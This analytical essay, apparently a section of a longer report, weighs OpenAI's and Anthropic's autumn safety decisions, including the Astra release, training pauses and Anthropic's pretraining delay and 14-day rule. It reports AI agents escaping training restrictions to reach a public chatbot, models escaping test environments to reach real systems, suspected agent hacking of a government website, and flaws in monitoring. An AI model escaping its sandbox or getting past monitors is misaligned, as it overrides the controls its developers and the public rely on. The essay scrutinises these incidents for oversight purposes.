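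On 1 September OpenAI gave Astra a Critical rating, making it the company's first model at that level. Two days later it began supplying the model to selected organisations, and it planned to add paying ChatGPT users and outside developers within days. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI said only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities.

OpenAI therefore released the model while trying to withhold its most dangerous capability. This makes sense if the safeguards hold, and OpenAI can tighten them or cut off access because it hosts the model. But the safeguards have to be better than an ordinary model's. In the earlier example, the highest acceptable chance of a flaw in a hosted release was 10%. If a Critical capability makes the harm ten times greater, the limit falls to about 1%.

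OpenAI deserves some credit for admitting to a capability that a company might be tempted to deny. But the admission was easier because the model could still go on sale two days later. The rating appears to have determined who could use Astra's cyber capabilities, but not whether the model was released to the public.

Critics can point out that the fast launch left SecureBio only four working days with Astra. SecureBio's work on biology was also irrelevant to the cyber rating.

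OpenAI can reply that it warned the public 27 days before the release, and that in the meantime it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. This answers the charge of secrecy better than the charge of haste. A warning that a model may be dangerous gives outsiders reason to worry, but they can't judge whether the safeguards are good enough without the final rating and the evidence for it. A gap of two or three weeks between the rating and the launch would have given them time to object.

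OpenAI's own framework raises a more serious doubt, because it requires adequate safeguards for a Critical model during development as well as at release. The Hugging Face breach happened in July, and on 20 September, 17 days after Astra's release began, an agent got around its restrictions during training. OpenAI treats the July breach and Astra's rating as separate developments. Neither incident shows that the safeguards on the public version failed, but both raise doubts about how well OpenAI controlled its models inside the company.

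OpenAI has given a general argument for selling such models. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's statement of 30 November defends commercial competition as giving users more choice and limiting the concentration of power. That may justify having several companies at the frontier, but it isn't a reason for a company to be the only judge of whether its own Critical model is ready.

### OpenAI's pauses and GPT-6.1 Astra

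Between August and the end of September, OpenAI also held back three times.

| Decision | What stopped | Stated reason | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| August pause | Reinforcement learning aimed at deployment, for two weeks, and the largest planned run for longer | The Hugging Face breach and the early evidence about Astra | OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August, after checking safeguards in smaller runs |
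| September pause | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Safety and security work | OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident of additional safeguards |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | A public release planned for October | The model's unauthorised behaviour | Customers kept the earlier GPT-6 Astra |

The September pause followed the escape on the 20th, in which an agent reached a public chatbot service while working on a training task. InfoCom cites a TechCrunch report that links the pause to a series of such incidents. In an emergency like this, a company is right to stop first and consult afterwards.

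OpenAI's cancellation of the GPT-6.1 Astra release on 28 September reflects well on its internal procedure. KTVU reports that the company's researchers had voiced the safety concerns, so staff objections reached someone who was willing to act on them. OpenAI's loss was limited because it still had a comparable model on sale, but companies don't often drop a flagship model within weeks of its planned launch.

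The August pause looks worse in hindsight, because OpenAI had to stop training again just over three weeks after it restarted its largest run. OpenAI can be criticized for restarting too early, since METR and Redwood had only recently found flaws in its monitoring and neither had verified the repairs. The September escape may not have involved any of these flaws, but a company should still let the people who found flaws in its monitoring test the repairs before it restarts.

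In OpenAI's defence, no amount of checking would have revealed every way out, and the company responded to the next failure with a broader pause. On the day it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it also tried to write down what it had learned by publishing its guidelines for safety cases in training. The guidelines could serve as a test for restarting, but OpenAI called them initial and expected them to change, so outsiders can't treat them as a fixed threshold for ending the September pause.

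OpenAI had probably resumed at least some of the training by mid-November. Its 16 November agreement with METR covers its largest reinforcement learning run to date, and by the end of the month it was describing the suspension as something it had done in September. Neither fact establishes when training restarted. When a developer ends a pause, it should announce the date, name the safeguard that made the restart acceptable and say who approved the restart.

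Business Today's *ChatGPT turns 4* reports that OpenAI accepted a competitive disadvantage for the September pause. The company cites the pause when it complains that it can't see its rivals' standards. The complaint is fair, but OpenAI could help its rivals follow its example by publishing how long the pause lasted and how much training it postponed. They might then be able to tell whether a similar pause would delay them by days or months.

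KTVU's timeline for 28 September also includes a report by the evaluator Transluce that AI agents had tried to hack a Canadian government website. Transluce didn't confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI, but said the tactics resembled those of OpenAI agents from around the same time. If the agents were OpenAI's, the incidents behind the pause may have reached further than the company's account suggests. Outsiders can sometimes find evidence of such attempts by examining the targeted systems, without access to the developer.

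### Anthropic's delay of its next model

On 30 November, 11 days after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced that it had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. In the passage that StanislavKrym reproduces, Amodei says that the company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it then had, and that no incident prompted the delay. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued, and that Anthropic would wait longer if it still wasn't satisfied in January.

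Some reports described this as a delayed release, including *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) and *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). But a model that hasn't begun pretraining is months away from release, and Amodei lists two other steps separately. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its classifiers for detecting misuse weren't good enough, and had limited internal use of one frontier model while it tested the model further and strengthened its monitoring.

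Anthropic had also already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that these include some senior technical leaders. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing on thezvi, cites the prospectus as giving around 5,300 employees at the end of September, so 100 people are about 2% of the company. Most of them come from the teams that build its models, and they are a larger share of those teams.

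Mathur also reports that Anthropic set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Fixing 18,000 trivial faults may matter less than fixing one that lets a thief copy the weights. Amodei says that AI-assisted searches are finding similar numbers of issues across the industry.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) gives a median estimate that the 42-day delay pushed back the arrival of dangerous AI by only two or three days, or about 5% to 7% of its length. He thinks his model slightly understates the effect. The effect is small because the company's other research continues.

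Amodei considers the delay substantial, but he and Lifland are measuring different things. A company can lose six weeks of its lead in pretraining without delaying the industry's progress by nearly that much. If Lifland is right, the delay would be hard to defend as a way of slowing the race, and the case for it depends almost entirely on the safety work. A thief who stole the next model's weights could undo every other safeguard, so a few weeks of work on security might well justify the delay.

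Mowshowitz had read Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company wouldn't slow the frontier unilaterally, apart from accepting embedded evaluators. The delay went a little further than that, but fell well short of a pause that rivals could join. Anthropic didn't ask rivals to match the delay, and its test for restarting depends on its own progress, not theirs. Johnson nevertheless reads the delay as an attempt to nudge rivals towards a larger halt.

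### Whether outsiders can verify the delay

Tech Trenches makes the sharpest criticism, that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see when pretraining starts, and that the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one generation of models and was about to spend its computing power on post-training anyway. If so, outsiders could mistake a normal gap between pretraining runs for restraint.

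The best evidence against this charge is that Anthropic disclosed a delay before the essay could bring it any publicity. It filed its prospectus publicly on 26 October and amended it on 2 November, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1*. In the risk section, Anthropic told investors that it had recently delayed pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month, and warned that safety measures could reduce its revenue and slow its progress relative to competitors. The filing came 35 days before the essay.

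The charge that Anthropic invented the delay in its prospectus is weak, because misleading investors carries legal risk. Tech Trenches accepts this reasoning and believes that Anthropic did move something.

The prospectus is less clear about the dates. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* takes it to mean that Anthropic had already paused training for more than a month. If that month had passed by 26 October, the run was due to start in September, which doesn't fit the essay. If Anthropic meant that it was delaying a November start by more than a month, the two accounts agree. The second reading is more natural, since six weeks is more than a month and both accounts describe a next-generation model. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing the original start date.

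The stated reasons also differ slightly. NDTV reports that the prospectus gave only one purpose, to protect the model's weights and the company's intellectual property from theft. In the essay, Amodei adds a second purpose, better alignment. Anthropic may have widened the work during November, or may have told investors only about the part that most directly affected its business. Either way, the prospectus supports the claim about security more strongly than the claim about alignment.

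Anthropic also disclosed in the prospectus that four of its models had escaped from test environments and reached real computer systems, in sessions of 10 to 34 hours. It had paused some higher-risk reinforcement learning as a result. Amodei says only that no incident caused the pretraining delay, so this doesn't contradict him, but the company had other, less voluntary reasons to be careful that autumn.

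Tech Trenches goes too far in claiming that nobody else could audit the schedule. METR's team inside Anthropic could look for the original plan, check whether the chips and data were ready in November, and record when the run begins. METR has already done harder work of this kind. From 12 August to 29 October, it examined internal data and interviewed staff, then estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (range 1.3 to 3 times). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, but a start date should be much easier to publish.

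Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post expects that an employee would expose a false pause. That is plausible, because many people would know when a large training run began, and they could report a false prospectus to the securities regulator. They would have far less to report if the delay was real but unimportant. An employee can show that a run started in December, but would struggle to show that Anthropic would have waited until January anyway.

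Outsiders can therefore be fairly confident that Anthropic delayed a run, but they can't be confident about how much it lost by doing so. If Anthropic starts the run in January as planned, it should say which alignment and security standards it has met and let METR say whether it agrees.

### The 14-day rule

Anthropic also announced that, as an experiment, it will wait 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research meant to make future models more capable. During the wait, it can use the model for safety and security research once it has confirmed that the model is safe to use internally. The pause gives human researchers time to study a new model before it helps develop the next one.

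In Lifland's model, such a rule would have more effect than the pretraining delay. If Anthropic followed the rule throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. These medians are uncertain, and they assume a lasting rule, whereas Anthropic has so far promised only a trial.

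Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic draws the line between capability research and safety research for itself, and that nobody has promised to check the 14 days or publish a log. The line is hard to draw because the same work can serve both purposes. For example, a new model might help write a tool that finds errors in another model's reasoning, and the tool could make the other model both easier to monitor and better at mathematics. Anthropic also has a strong reason to draw the line generously, since it has told investors that it will lose to rivals if it doesn't automate its research.

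Such a short wait would also do little for outside scrutiny. If it had applied to Mythos Preview and started when internal use began, it would have ended on 10 March, four weeks before the public heard of the model. The rule would be more useful if Anthropic gave an embedded evaluator the record of every job that used the new model during the 14 days. The company already plans to log its critical AI development, so it wouldn't have to build a new system.

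### The share price

Anthropic's shares rose about 7% at the market open on 30 November, according to Nolan, and closed 15.9% higher at $106.45, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

Several things could have moved the price that day. Tech Trenches points out that MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was adding the shares to its global indexes at the close, so funds that track those indexes had to buy them. Nolan reports weekend rumours, which Anthropic hadn't confirmed, that it had found a way to defeat encryption with AI. Amodei's essay also contained good news for investors, that Claude was helping the company replace outside software with its own. Mynavi News reports that shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell during the day. The rise doesn't show what investors thought of the delay or why Anthropic announced it.

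Tech Trenches sees a pattern in the timing of Anthropic's warnings. It lists warnings that came within days of a product launch or financing event, though it concedes that it can't prove anyone planned the timing. But if a company has one launch or financing event a month, about three quarters of all dates fall within 11 days of one, so Anthropic's warnings would usually seem well timed even if it had picked the dates at random.

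### The four decisions compared

The table applies the six questions to each decision. "Not public" means Anthropic hasn't disclosed the fact, and "unclear" means OpenAI's statements don't settle the point.

| Question | Mythos Preview and Fable 5 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's pauses and GPT-6.1 Astra | Anthropic's delay and 14-day rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What kind of act, and could anyone undo it? | Internal use, limited access, then a hosted release. Anthropic could end access, but not undo past use | A hosted release with the cyber capabilities restricted. OpenAI could end access, but not undo past use | Two halts in training and a cancelled release. All reversible except for the lost time | A delayed training run and a short wait before research use. Both reversible except for the lost time |
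| Which argument justified acting alone? | Defenders needed a head start, and the public release needed better safeguards | Safeguards would keep the dangerous capability from most users | Agents had escaped their restrictions, and GPT-6.1 Astra behaved worse than its predecessor | The next model needed better security and alignment than Anthropic had |
| What evidence did the developer publish? | A detailed system card. Not public: full details of how staff used the model in its first six weeks | The Critical rating, two days before the release began | Accounts of the incidents and new guidelines for training | A prospectus and an essay. Not public: the exact original start date |
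| Who decided, and who could overrule them? | The company's leaders, under a policy that didn't require them to withhold the model | The company's leaders, with advice from an internal safety group | The company's leaders, after researchers raised concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra | The company's leaders. Outside shareholders have little power to reverse it |
| Who outside checked? | Partners tested the model on their own software, and government testers examined Fable 5's safeguards | SecureBio, for four days and on biology, among others | METR and Redwood found flaws in the monitoring but hadn't verified the fixes | METR has the access to check. Not public: whether anyone has confirmed the dates |
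| What would end or reverse it? | Better safeguards ended the wait. Not public: how well they had to perform | OpenAI can restrict or withdraw the model. Unclear: which findings would make it do so | Additional safeguards. Unclear: when the September pause ended and on what test | Enough progress on safety by January. Not public: how much is enough |
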